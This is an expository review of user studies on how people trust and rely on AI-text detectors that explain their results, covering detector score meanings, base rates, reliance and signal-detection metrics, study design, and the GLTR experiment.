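# User studies of trust in AI-text detectors that explain their results

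## What detectors show their users, and what calibrated trust means

An AI-text detector is software that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Its users include teachers and editors. Many detectors now show some evidence along with the estimate, such as highlighted sentences or a written reason. Suppose a teacher pastes in a student's essay and gets back "95% AI" with four sentences highlighted. She has to judge whether this result is likely to be right before deciding whether to raise it with the student.

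Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, imagine a professor who accuses a student based on a detector's score and then cannot defend the score at a hearing. Their detector, TELL, is meant to help by attaching written reasons to passages of the text. Other developers have tried other kinds of evidence, also hoping that people who can see the grounds for a result will accept it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Only user studies can show whether people do this, and understanding those studies requires some knowledge of what the scores and highlights mean.

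### How a text becomes a score, and a score a label

A detector typically computes a score from the text and compares it with a threshold. *ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025), a research detector simple enough to follow by hand, cuts a text into stretches of at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each stretch, it retrieves the ten most similar stretches from a store of texts of known origin and records what share of the ten came from a language model. The score is the average of these shares. If the score is above the threshold, the detector labels the text "LLM"; otherwise, it labels it "Human". A score of 0.95 would mean that 95% of the retrieved stretches were machine-written. That is evidence about who wrote the text, but the procedure gives no reason to read it as a 95% chance that a machine did.

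The developer chooses the threshold. A higher one produces fewer false positives (human-written texts labelled as AI-generated) but more missed AI texts. Koike and colleagues report accuracy at a threshold that mislabels 1% of human texts, a common convention in research. Commercial detectors also tend to keep false positives low, and Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that they may miss many AI texts as a result.

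No choice of threshold removes both errors so long as people and models can produce the same texts. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the standard result. Let $P_H(x)$ be the probability that the human source produces the text $x$, and $P_A(x)$ the probability that the AI source does. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest average error any detector can reach is

$$R_{\text{best}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\right],$$

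where TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of $|P_H(x) - P_A(x)|$ over all possible texts. It is 0 when the two sources are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. At a distance of 0.9, then, even a perfect algorithm would be wrong 5% of the time. A longer text may carry more evidence and so allow a lower error, but a cleverer program working on the same words cannot go below the floor.

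Schnell also asks what an instructor may conclude from "98% AI-generated". Most readers take it as the probability that an AI wrote the essay, but it could equally be a rescaled model score, a percentile within some reference collection, or the share of sentences that look AI-like. A score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the texts scored "90% AI-generated" are AI-generated. Calibration holds only for a particular mix of texts, so a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts can be badly off in a classroom where AI essays are rare.

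### What the leading products display

GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, returns one of three classes (AI, Mixed or Human) and a percentage. According to its support page, updated in October 2026, the percentage is the model's confidence in its classification of the whole text, so "100% AI" does not mean that a model wrote every sentence. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives an example of an article that a person wrote and ChatGPT polished, which scored 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. The company explicitly claims calibration for its API. According to GPTZero's *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, 90% means that the detector is right 90% of the time on similar documents.

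GPTZero also labels each result by confidence. It puts its error rate below 2% for "highly confident", at around 10% for "moderately confident" and at 14% or more for "uncertain". These rates are about the most direct help with trust that any of these products offers, although the company doesn't give the mix of human and AI texts behind them. In the more detailed scan, yellow marks sentences that pushed the result towards AI and green marks those that pushed it towards human, with darker shades for stronger effects. Sentences without colour can still affect the result.

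Turnitin, whose software many schools use to check for plagiarism, instead reports the percentage of qualifying text that its detector labels as likely AI-generated. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the Similarity Report* defines qualifying text as prose sentences in a longer piece of writing. Turnitin highlights the sentences it labels. Between 1% and 19%, it shows an asterisk, with no score or highlights, because the company's own tests found more false positives in that range. Turnitin says its result should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

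Pangram Labs has changed what its detector's score means. Its chief executive, Spero, explained in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* (2025) that a 99% score meant 99% confidence that AI had produced some portion of the text. By version 3.3, the score ran from 0 to 1 and measured how heavily AI was involved. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) uses cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to divide the score into four labels: human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI.

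Pangram 4, released in July 2026, labels each passage as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated and reports what fraction of the document's characters falls in each class. A document counts as human if at least 90% of its characters are classed as human, as AI if at least 80% are classed as AI-generated, and as mixed otherwise. Each passage also gets a score equal to the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". In *Pangram 4*, Utomo (2026), who works for a company that sells AI writing software, quotes the maker's warning that this score is "not the probability of the displayed discrete label". The accompanying confidence grade (high, medium or low) is not a calibrated probability either.

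A score of "95% AI" could mean that the detector is 95% confident in its verdict on the whole essay, or that it attributes 95% of the essay to AI. GPTZero has described this ambiguity, noting that "50%" could mean even odds that a document is AI-written or that half of it is. Colours can also mislead. Utomo reproduces a complaint from a teacher who scanned a student's work in overlapping sections and found that paragraphs marked green in the first scan turned red in the second. Pangram scores text in windows of 512 tokens, and a paragraph's label depends partly on its neighbours.

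A teacher can also ask a chatbot instead of using a specialised detector. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single text and a plain instruction. On 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, with the same false-positive rate. (One author works at Pangram Labs.) Unlike most trained detectors, general-purpose models write out their reasons on request.

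### Four kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is anything shown beside the result to show why the detector reached it. User studies have tested four main kinds. The first, third and fourth examples below are invented.

- Word highlights mark the words or sentences that pushed the result one way or the other: "moreover" and "multifaceted" appear in dark yellow. The scores behind the colours are called feature attributions, and SHAP and LIME are two common methods for computing them.
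- Similar examples show passages of known origin that resemble the text. In ExaGPT, a sentence about a novel published in 1993 appears with ten near matches, most of them from language models.
- If-then rules state a condition that was enough for the result: "if the text contains no contractions and every paragraph has the same length, then AI".
- Written reasons put the case in sentences: "The essay cites a book that does not exist, which suggests a language model."

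A good explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately shows what drove the result, while a persuasive one may not be. Creo and Ranganath object that SHAP and similar methods lack faithfulness because they are separate procedures that try to explain a score the detector has already produced.

Written reasons can be unfaithful too. Desai and colleagues found that in 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as a sign that the text was older than language models. When they changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. Readers of those explanations would have thought the date mattered to the verdict, but it mostly did not. Where people had supplied the ideas and AI the prose, the model's accuracy on the prose was 80.3% overall but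 only 35.4% when it used the date argument. Users could therefore have treated that argument as a reason for suspicion, but only after seeing these statistics.

### Trust, reliance and the cost of each error

In this literature, trust is a person's belief that the detector will be right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the person accepts or overrules the result. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a teacher with 120 essays to mark may doubt the detector but accept its results anyway.

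Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, argue that explanations should aim to calibrate trust case by case rather than simply raise it. Calibrated trust is higher where the detector is more likely to be right and lower where it is more likely to be wrong. An advertised accuracy of 99% may instead make a teacher more willing to believe every result, including the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues cite research on other automated systems that found failures in both directions: "automation bias", in which people rely on a machine too much, and "algorithm aversion", in which they abandon it after seeing it make a mistake.

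Appropriate reliance is the behavior that corresponds to calibrated trust. It means accepting the detector's result when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong result, and its rate is the share of wrong results that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting a right result, and its rate is the share of right results that people reject. The formulas that studies use build on both rates. Both are necessary because a teacher who accepts every result has an underreliance rate of zero but an overreliance rate of 100%, and one who rejects every result has the reverse.

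Neither error corresponds to a single kind of harm, because a detector can be wrong about human texts and about AI texts.

| Detector's result | If the teacher accepts it | If she overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI", and right | AI use found | Missed case (underreliance) |
| "AI", and wrong | False accusation (overreliance) | Student cleared |
| "Human", and right | Student left alone | False accusation (underreliance) |
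| "Human", and wrong | Missed case (overreliance) | AI use found |

Detector makers and researchers broadly agree that a false accusation is worse than a missed AI text. Desai and colleagues call it "far worse", and Masrour and colleagues list reputational damage and emotional trauma among its effects. Koike and colleagues cite web writers whose careers suffered from wrong labels. Suspicion alone can also do harm. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and for whether a detector classed the essay as AI-generated. A missed case leaves the reader without an honest measure of the student's ability, and where places are limited it can also disadvantage applicants who kept to the rules.

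To overrule a detector well, a person needs some knowledge that the detector lacks. In experiments on predicting incomes, Zhang and colleagues found that calibrated trust alone did not guarantee better decisions, and they suggest that people may also need knowledge that compensates for the machine's errors. A teacher may be able to compare a text with the student's earlier work, but the admissions officers had only the essays. They separated AI from human texts with an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with GPTZero's labels taken as the truth. That shows some skill, but it gives them little basis for overruling a detector that does much better.

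### Why the same flag deserves different trust in different places

How much a teacher should trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of reviewed texts that are AI-generated. In a hypothetical example, a school runs 1,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 100 of the essays are AI-generated, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the 900 human essays, so 80 of the 89 flags, or 90%, are correct. If only 20 are AI-generated, it flags 16 of them and about 10 of the 980 human essays, so about 16 of the 26 flags, or 62%, are correct.

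In general, with base rate $b$, detection rate $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

| Base rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged essays that are human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 99% | 83% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 90% | 98% |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | about 10 of 980 | 62% | over 99% |

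In the last column, by contrast, AI use is common, so a flag is nearly always right, but a "human" result deserves less trust because the detector has missed 100 essays. Schnell gives a more extreme example, using a detector that is right about 95% of AI texts and 95% of human ones. Its flags are right 95% of the time when half the essays are AI-generated, but only 16% of the time when 1% are.

Real base rates vary at least this much. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT was released. By 2025, 56% of applicants had at least one essay that the detector classed as AI-written with high confidence (69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones). A flag on an essay from 2021 would almost certainly have been an error, however convincing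 the highlights, but few teachers have such figures for their own classes.

The illustration's false-positive rate of 1% is close to what some detector makers quote. Turnitin gave a rate of less than 1% for documents in which it found more than 20% AI writing, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), and GPTZero still gives 1%. The best current systems do much better on benchmark texts. When Desai and colleagues tested 9,687 English documents by human writers, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. At one error in 10,000, more than 99% of flags in the illustration would be right even with a base rate of 2%. For ordinary English prose, the base rate is therefore a smaller worry with the strongest detectors than it was in 2023. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors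 wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 had no false positives on the same essays.

Such averages still hide differences between texts and writers. The false-positive rates that Masrour and colleagues give for Pangram 3.3 range from 0.00% on speeches and movie scripts to 0.49% on poetry, with English academic writing at 0.02%. Utomo reports an objection from an online discussion that a detector may repeatedly flag a writer with an unusual style, so ten flags on one person's work are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Utomo knows of no published per-author error rates.

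The rate also depends on what counts as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from academic papers published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a language model lightly edited them, it flagged 64% and GPTZero flagged 38%. These flags are false positives if the person who did the research and drafted the abstract is still its author. If a light edit is enough to make a text AI-written, the flags are correct and GPTZero missed most of the edited abstracts. A teacher who allows AI for polishing but not for drafting cannot tell from the flag alone which one a student used it for.

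From the base rate and the error rates, the teacher can work out how far to trust flags in general. In the 10% school, she can work out that 9 of her 89 flags are probably wrong, but not which 9. An explanation is supposed to help her identify them, which requires a difference between the right flags and the wrong ones that she can see.

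## How studies measure whether trust is calibrated

If explanations help a teacher spot a detector's errors, she should accept its correct results more often than its wrong ones, and by a wider margin than she would without explanations. Researchers have measured this, or something close to it, in many ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, eight reported underreliance and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. The reviewers found little consensus on which measures to use. The choice matters because the same behaviour can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another.

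### What people report

The simplest approach is to ask people whether they trust the machine. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of a classifier. Half of them also saw LIME word highlights. Afterwards everyone rated four statements, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", on a seven-point scale. The four ratings agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha was 0.89). The highlights made no detectable difference to average trust, which was 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them.

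An overall trust score records a person's general opinion of a detector, but calibration depends on whether they trust its right results more than its wrong ones. Suppose two teachers give a detector the same score. One may trust every flag moderately, while the other may trust the right flags completely and the wrong ones hardly at all. To tell them apart, a study would have to ask for a trust rating after each text and compare the ratings for right and wrong results.

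Reported trust partly predicts behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, it correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425 and accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. More trusting participants also used the underlying evidence less. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with more trust were more likely to adopt correct advice and less likely to resist wrong advice, as one would expect if the questionnaire measures a general readiness to accept advice. However, in *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that people given made-up explanations reported more trust, although fewer of them followed the machine.

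People can also rate an explanation as helpful when it misleads them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people whether a language model had answered difficult science and mathematics problems correctly. Some participants saw an explanation that argued only in favour of the model's answer. They rated it as helpful 83% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of explanation in the study, but they also accepted 58% of the wrong answers, more than any other group.

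Confidence ratings measure how sure people are of their own answers, usually before and after they see the machine's. They can show an influence that the answers don't, as when a teacher still thinks a student wrote an essay after a detector flags it, but their confidence drops from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale. But a change in confidence is useful only if it goes in the right direction, and people can easily become more confident in a wrong answer. In the hotel-review experiment, the direction of the effect is unclear because the paper's text reports that highlights increased the gain in confidence, while its table shows a larger gain without them (0.19 versus 0.06).

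### What people do with the results

Behavioural measures are based on whether people accept or overrule each result. In a hypothetical experiment with 100 texts, the detector is right on 80 and wrong on 20. One group sees only the results and accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Another group also sees explanations and accepts 90% of the right results and 80% of the wrong ones.

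| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong results accepted (overreliance) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right results rejected (underreliance) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Agreement with the detector | 66% | 88% |
| Final accuracy | 66% | 76% |
| Accepted results that are wrong (false trust) | 15% | 18% |

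Agreement is the share of all results that people accept. It rose by 22 points, but this figure combines the 16 extra right results that people accepted with the 6 extra wrong ones. Some studies instead count how often people switch to the machine's answer. That count has the same problem unless the researchers separate switches to right answers from switches to wrong ones.

Final accuracy looks like a better test, since it is what a school would care about. With only two labels, a person who overrules a wrong result automatically gives the right answer. If the detector is right on a share $p$ of the texts, and people accept a share $a$ of its right results and a share $w$ of its wrong ones, then

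$$\text{final accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-w).$$

Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 70% of its correct results and 50% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 66%. With explanations, they accept 90% of the correct results and 80% of the wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. A paper that reported only accuracy would credit the explanations with a ten-point improvement, even though the gap between people's acceptance of correct and wrong results fell from 20 points to 10. Their accuracy rose because they accepted more results from a detector that was usually right. Someone who accepted every result would have scored 80%.

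If the detector is right on only 50 of the 100 texts and people behave exactly as before, their accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. By the formula, the explanations in this example raise accuracy if the detector is right more than 60% of the time and lower it if the detector is right less often. So whether a study finds that explanations help or hurt can depend on which detector the researchers used.

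Zhang and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Every aid the experimenters added made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. With such a large difference in skill, anything that persuades people to defer will improve their accuracy. Accuracy can also stay the same while people's reliance on the AI changes. In *Who's the Author?* (Bao, Baumler and colleagues, 2025), 95 people tried to identify who had written each text. No type of explanation improved accuracy overall, but some types led to more overreliance than others.

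The overreliance rate is calculated only from the detector's wrong results and the underreliance rate only from its right ones, so neither depends on $p$. A study needs to report both, since general suspicion of the detector lowers overreliance and raises underreliance. It also helps to split each rate by label, because a pooled overreliance rate of 50% could consist mostly of false accusations or mostly of missed cases.

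Weighing errors by how much harm they do can also reverse the conclusion. If all 100 results in the example are "AI" flags, people with explanations miss 16 fewer AI texts but make 6 more false accusations. The explanations then help overall only if a false accusation is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a missed AI text (16 divided by 6), and most teachers would presumably consider it worse than that.

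False trust turns the question around by starting from what people accepted. Palod and colleagues define it as

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{results judged right that are in fact wrong}}{\text{all results judged right}}.$$

False trust is a useful measure for a student who faces an accusation because it is the chance that a flag the teacher believed was wrong. In the invented experiment, it is 10 of 66 (15%) without explanations and 16 of 88 (18%) with them. With a detector that is right 50% of the time, the same behaviour gives 42% and 47%. False trust therefore depends on the detector's accuracy as well as on the person, so researchers cannot directly compare it across studies that used different shares of wrong results.

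False trust can also fall for the wrong reason. Palod and colleagues point out that a person who judged nearly everything to be wrong would have very low false trust but would be useless as a judge. In their own results, false trust fell from 47.3% to 43.9% with one-sided explanations, even though people accepted more wrong answers (58.0%, up from 54.2%). Acceptance of right answers rose more, from 60.4% to 74.0%, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers people accepted. They write in their introduction that these explanations significantly increased false trust, but their table shows that false trust fell and overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers, increased.

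### Answering twice

An overreliance rate counts a person as having accepted a wrong result even if she would have made the same mistake alone. To find out how the machine's result changed people's answers, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw it. In the two-stage design, participants read a text and answer, then see the machine's result and may change their answer. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used some version of this design.

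If the two labels are "human-written" and "AI-generated", there are four combinations of a person's first answer and the detector's result. In each, the person's final answer may agree or disagree with the detector.

| First answer | Detector | Ends up with the detector | Ends up against the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches and is right | Holds firm and is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Switches and is wrong | Holds firm and is right |
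| Right | Right | Keeps a right answer | Abandons a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Keeps a wrong answer | Abandons a wrong answer |

Schemmer and colleagues count only the top two rows. When the detector confirms what somebody already thought, an observer cannot tell whether she relied on the detector or on herself. If she then abandons an answer that she and the detector shared, she has relied on neither. From the remaining cases they form two ratios:

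$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switches from a wrong answer to right advice}}{\text{all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to switch would score 1 on both.

The ratios can lead to a quite different conclusion from the plain rates. Suppose that people in the invented experiment are right on 60% of the texts at first, whether the detector is right or wrong, and that they always keep an answer it agrees with. They then disagree with it on 32 of its 80 right results and 12 of its 20 wrong ones. Without explanations, they switch to its answer on 8 of the 32 and 2 of the 12, so relative AI reliance is 25% and relative self-reliance is 83%. They end up accepting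 10 of the 20 wrong results, so the overreliance rate is 50%, but the detector misled them on only 2 of those texts because they had already made the other 8 mistakes by themselves.

With explanations, they switch on 24 of the 32 and 8 of the 12, so relative AI reliance rises to 75% and relative self-reliance falls to 33%. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern in a real study. Explanations containing examples produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, and lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all. Reporting only one of the ratios could have made the same explanations look plainly good or plainly bad.

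How high the two ratios should be depends on the task. Schemmer and colleagues propose that reliance counts as appropriate when the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. Write $CA$ for the number of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, and $IA$ for the number with a right first answer and wrong advice. As long as people keep the answers that the machine confirms, they beat the machine when

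$$\text{relative self-reliance} \times IA > (1 - \text{relative AI reliance}) \times CA.$$

The left side is the number of the detector's errors that a person corrects, and the right side is the number of its correct results that the person rejects. In the invented experiment, people without explanations correct 10 errors and reject 24 correct results, while people with explanations correct 4 and reject 8. Their accuracies are again 66% and 76%, which are 14 and 4 points below the detector's 80%. The detector helps both groups do better than the 60% they would have managed alone, but the school would have got more right answers by using the detector without them.

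Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first changes the task, because people have already thought about the text when they see the result and may be anchored to their first answer. Earlier research suggests that answering first can reduce overreliance. The procedure may partly explain the low relative AI reliance in their own experiment (about 30% without highlights). A teacher who opens a detector's report usually sees the percentage before she has formed any view of the essay, so two-stage studies may make people look more independent than they would be at work. As an alternative, the researchers suggest estimating the first answers from other people who did the task without a machine.

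The ratios are also based on few observations. Each participant in the hotel-review experiment saw 16 reviews, eight with wrong advice. Since people were right a little over half the time at first, each probably had only about four chances to switch to correct advice and four to resist wrong advice. Someone who is very good at the task will have fewer chances to switch correctly, and someone who is very bad at it will have fewer chances to resist wrong advice.

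### Better judgement or more acceptance

People may accept more right results because they have got better at recognising them, or because they now accept more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, provides a separate number for each. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice from AI. Let $H$ be the share of right results that people accept and $F$ the share of wrong results that they accept. Then

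$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1.

In signal detection theory, each result strikes a person as more or less believable, and she accepts those above some threshold. Right results tend to seem more believable to her than wrong ones, although the two groups overlap. Discrimination, $d'$, is the difference between the average believability of the two groups, in standard deviations. It is zero if she cannot tell them apart. Response bias, $c$, describes where she puts the threshold, and is negative if she is inclined to accept results and positive if she is inclined to reject them.

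In the invented experiment, $d'$ goes from 0.52 without explanations to 0.44 with them, while $c$ goes from −0.26 to −1.06. With explanations, people were still about as bad at telling right results from wrong ones, but they were much more willing to accept both. The gap between the two acceptance rates halves, but $d'$ falls by less because moving from 80% to 90% takes a larger shift in belief than moving from 50% to 60%. The formula for $d'$ assumes that believability follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong results. That may not be true, so it helps when a study also reports the two acceptance rates.

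Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from skin cancer to fake reviews. When people had the right answer and the AI contradicted them, they kept their answer 80% of the time. That rate alone is weak evidence of good judgement, because they also kept their answer 66% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Converting the two pooled rates gives a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a clearly positive $c$ of about 0.63. Berger and colleagues conclude that people discriminate too poorly and also take too little advice, given that the AI in these datasets was right 77% of the time. In datasets that included explanations, they found no clear overall rise in discrimination.

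Participants without highlights switched to wrong advice in 28.1% of the cases where they could have and to right advice in 29.6%, so they seem to have kept to their first answers regardless of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead took these participants' 72% relative self-reliance as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. With highlights, the switching rates were 30.6% and 38.9%, so the gap grew from 1.5 points to 8.3. This increase of nearly 7 points is encouraging, but chance could easily produce it, because the standard error is about 3 points on each of the four rates and therefore about 6 points on the increase.

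The paper argues that highlights did more than increase general acceptance of advice, because relative AI reliance rose significantly while relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. That inference is weak, because one change can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tests the difference directly. In that study, explanations improved appropriate reliance overall, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). But the effect of explanations on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice (p = 0.387), and the paper cautions against taking the result as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

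Palod and colleagues' rates also support a somewhat different conclusion from the one in their abstract. They call explanations that argued both for and against the model's answer the only kind that improved people's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers. Only these two-sided explanations and short summaries of the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by more than rounding could explain, and the summaries had smaller effects. Converted to $d'$, however, the two-sided explanations score 0.54 and the model's full reasoning trace scores 0.57, against 0.16 for the answer alone. The full trace made people accept many more right answers while leaving their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. With about 25 people in each group, even the improvement over the answer alone is uncertain.

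Authorship studies can cause confusion because $d'$ may measure either how well people tell AI texts from human texts or how well they tell a detector's right results from its wrong ones. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the first measure, with participants judging whether their teammates were people or machines. Only the second bears on calibrated trust, because a teacher who copied every label from an excellent detector would score very well on the first without showing any ability to tell when the detector was wrong.

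Berger and colleagues show that a greater readiness to accept an AI's advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person and can reduce it when the person is better. The best threshold for accepting advice also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for people working with automatic classifiers. If a false accusation is much worse than a missed case, a teacher should need more convincing to accept a verdict of "AI" than one of "human". A school can change teachers' general readiness without explanations, for example by telling them how accurate the detector is. Explanations are specifically meant to improve discrimination.

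### What a sound design needs

To measure discrimination, a study has to show people enough wrong results. If a detector is wrong on 2% of texts and each participant reads 20, it takes 250 participants to collect 100 judgements of wrong results. The strongest current detectors make so few errors on ordinary English prose that a random sample might contain none. Researchers therefore deliberately select texts that the detector gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was 86% accurate, but they chose each person's reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. Palod and colleagues also used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, reasoning that people who trusted every answer from a nearly perfect model would seem to do well under any condition.

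Final accuracy in such a study is a poor guide to accuracy in a school, where detector errors are rarer. Researchers can estimate the latter by putting the measured acceptance rates into the accuracy formula with a realistic value of $p$, but this assumes that people would behave the same way in both settings. Participants who see frequent errors may become warier than a teacher whose detector has not obviously failed all year.

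A study also needs a group that sees the result without an explanation, so that researchers can separate the effect of the highlights from the effect of the "AI" label above them. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *From Text to Trust*, which studied written analyses by a language model. The control group saw only the AI's recommendation, while two other groups saw the same kind of recommendation with the analyses, either one at a time or all together.

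A further condition in which people work without the detector shows whether they benefit from it. Explanations might help people do better than they would with a bare label, but still worse than if they had read the text unaided. In a two-stage study, the answers people give before seeing the advice can partly stand in for this condition, and Schemmer and colleagues used them that way. Without highlights, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it, and with highlights it rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. However, these participants had already seen the classifier's advice on earlier reviews and may have learned from it, whereas a separate group would have seen no advice.

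Researchers must also report the base rate, which is the share of texts that are AI-generated, and what they told participants about it. The base rate differs from the share of results that are wrong, and readers need both to work out what a study's accuracy would mean elsewhere. Telling people that most of the texts are AI-generated might lead them to accept more "AI" results without judging any text better. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this as a check in an experiment where language models are the judges. Its prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should change how readily a judge answers "AI" but not how well it distinguishes AI text from human text.

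Finally, the analysis has to allow for repeated answers by the same person. Twenty-five people who each judge eight answers produce 200 judgements, but a trusting person will tend to accept all eight and a sceptical one to reject them. If $n$ judgements come in groups of $m$ per person, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

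independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 judgements are worth about 83. Palod and colleagues pooled the judgements in each group to compute their rates, and anyone who treated these as 200 separate observations would be too confident in the differences. Researchers can avoid the problem with a statistical model that gives each person her own tendency to accept, or by computing a score for each person first and comparing the scores.

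Individual scores need care when there are few texts. A participant who accepts all four of the wrong results she sees has an acceptance rate of 100%, for which $z$ is infinite. The usual remedy, used in the study of online teammates, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The texts also need care, because if all participants read the same few, one unusual essay that misleads everybody can account for much of a measured difference.

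Even a study that measures calibration well may have tested the wrong people. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on novices. A crowd worker who has never marked an essay may have no judgment of their own to compare with a detector's highlights. Seven of the experiments also used a simulated AI instead of a real one.

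## Experiments in which people classify texts with a detector's help

The most direct way to test whether a detector that explains its results helps people is to have them use it to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each text, and count how often they are right. Researchers did this in 2019 and 2023 with tools that displayed their evidence. People did better with the tool in both experiments, but neither design shows whether seeing the evidence caused the improvement.

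### GLTR: colouring words by how predictable they are

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presents a tool of the same name, pronounced "glitter", that colors each word in a text by how highly a language model ranks it among the possible next words. Words in the top 10 appear in green, the rest of the top 100 in yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 in red and all others in purple. After "The children fed the", for instance, "ducks" might be green and "accountant" purple. Most language systems write by picking words from near the top of such a ranking, while people pick unlikely words more often, so a passage in almost solid green and yellow suggests that a machine wrote it.

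GLTR draws three charts above the text. They show the ranks of the chosen words, their probabilities, and the model's uncertainty at each position. The uncertainty chart is useful because human writers used low-ranked words even where the model's uncertainty was low.

A program can use the same signal without a human reader. Gehrmann and colleagues tested this on 50 texts from each of three machine sources and three human ones. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each colour band separated machine from human texts with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that used the words themselves.

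Thirty-five volunteers from a university class on language processing took part in the human study. Each student judged five texts without the detector's colours, had a brief tutorial, and then judged five more with the colours, under a limit of 90 seconds. Both sets contained two texts by GPT-2, one by Heliograf (the *Washington Post*'s automated reporting system) and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%, a statistically significant gain even after the researchers allowed for whether a student was a native speaker and how difficult they found the task.

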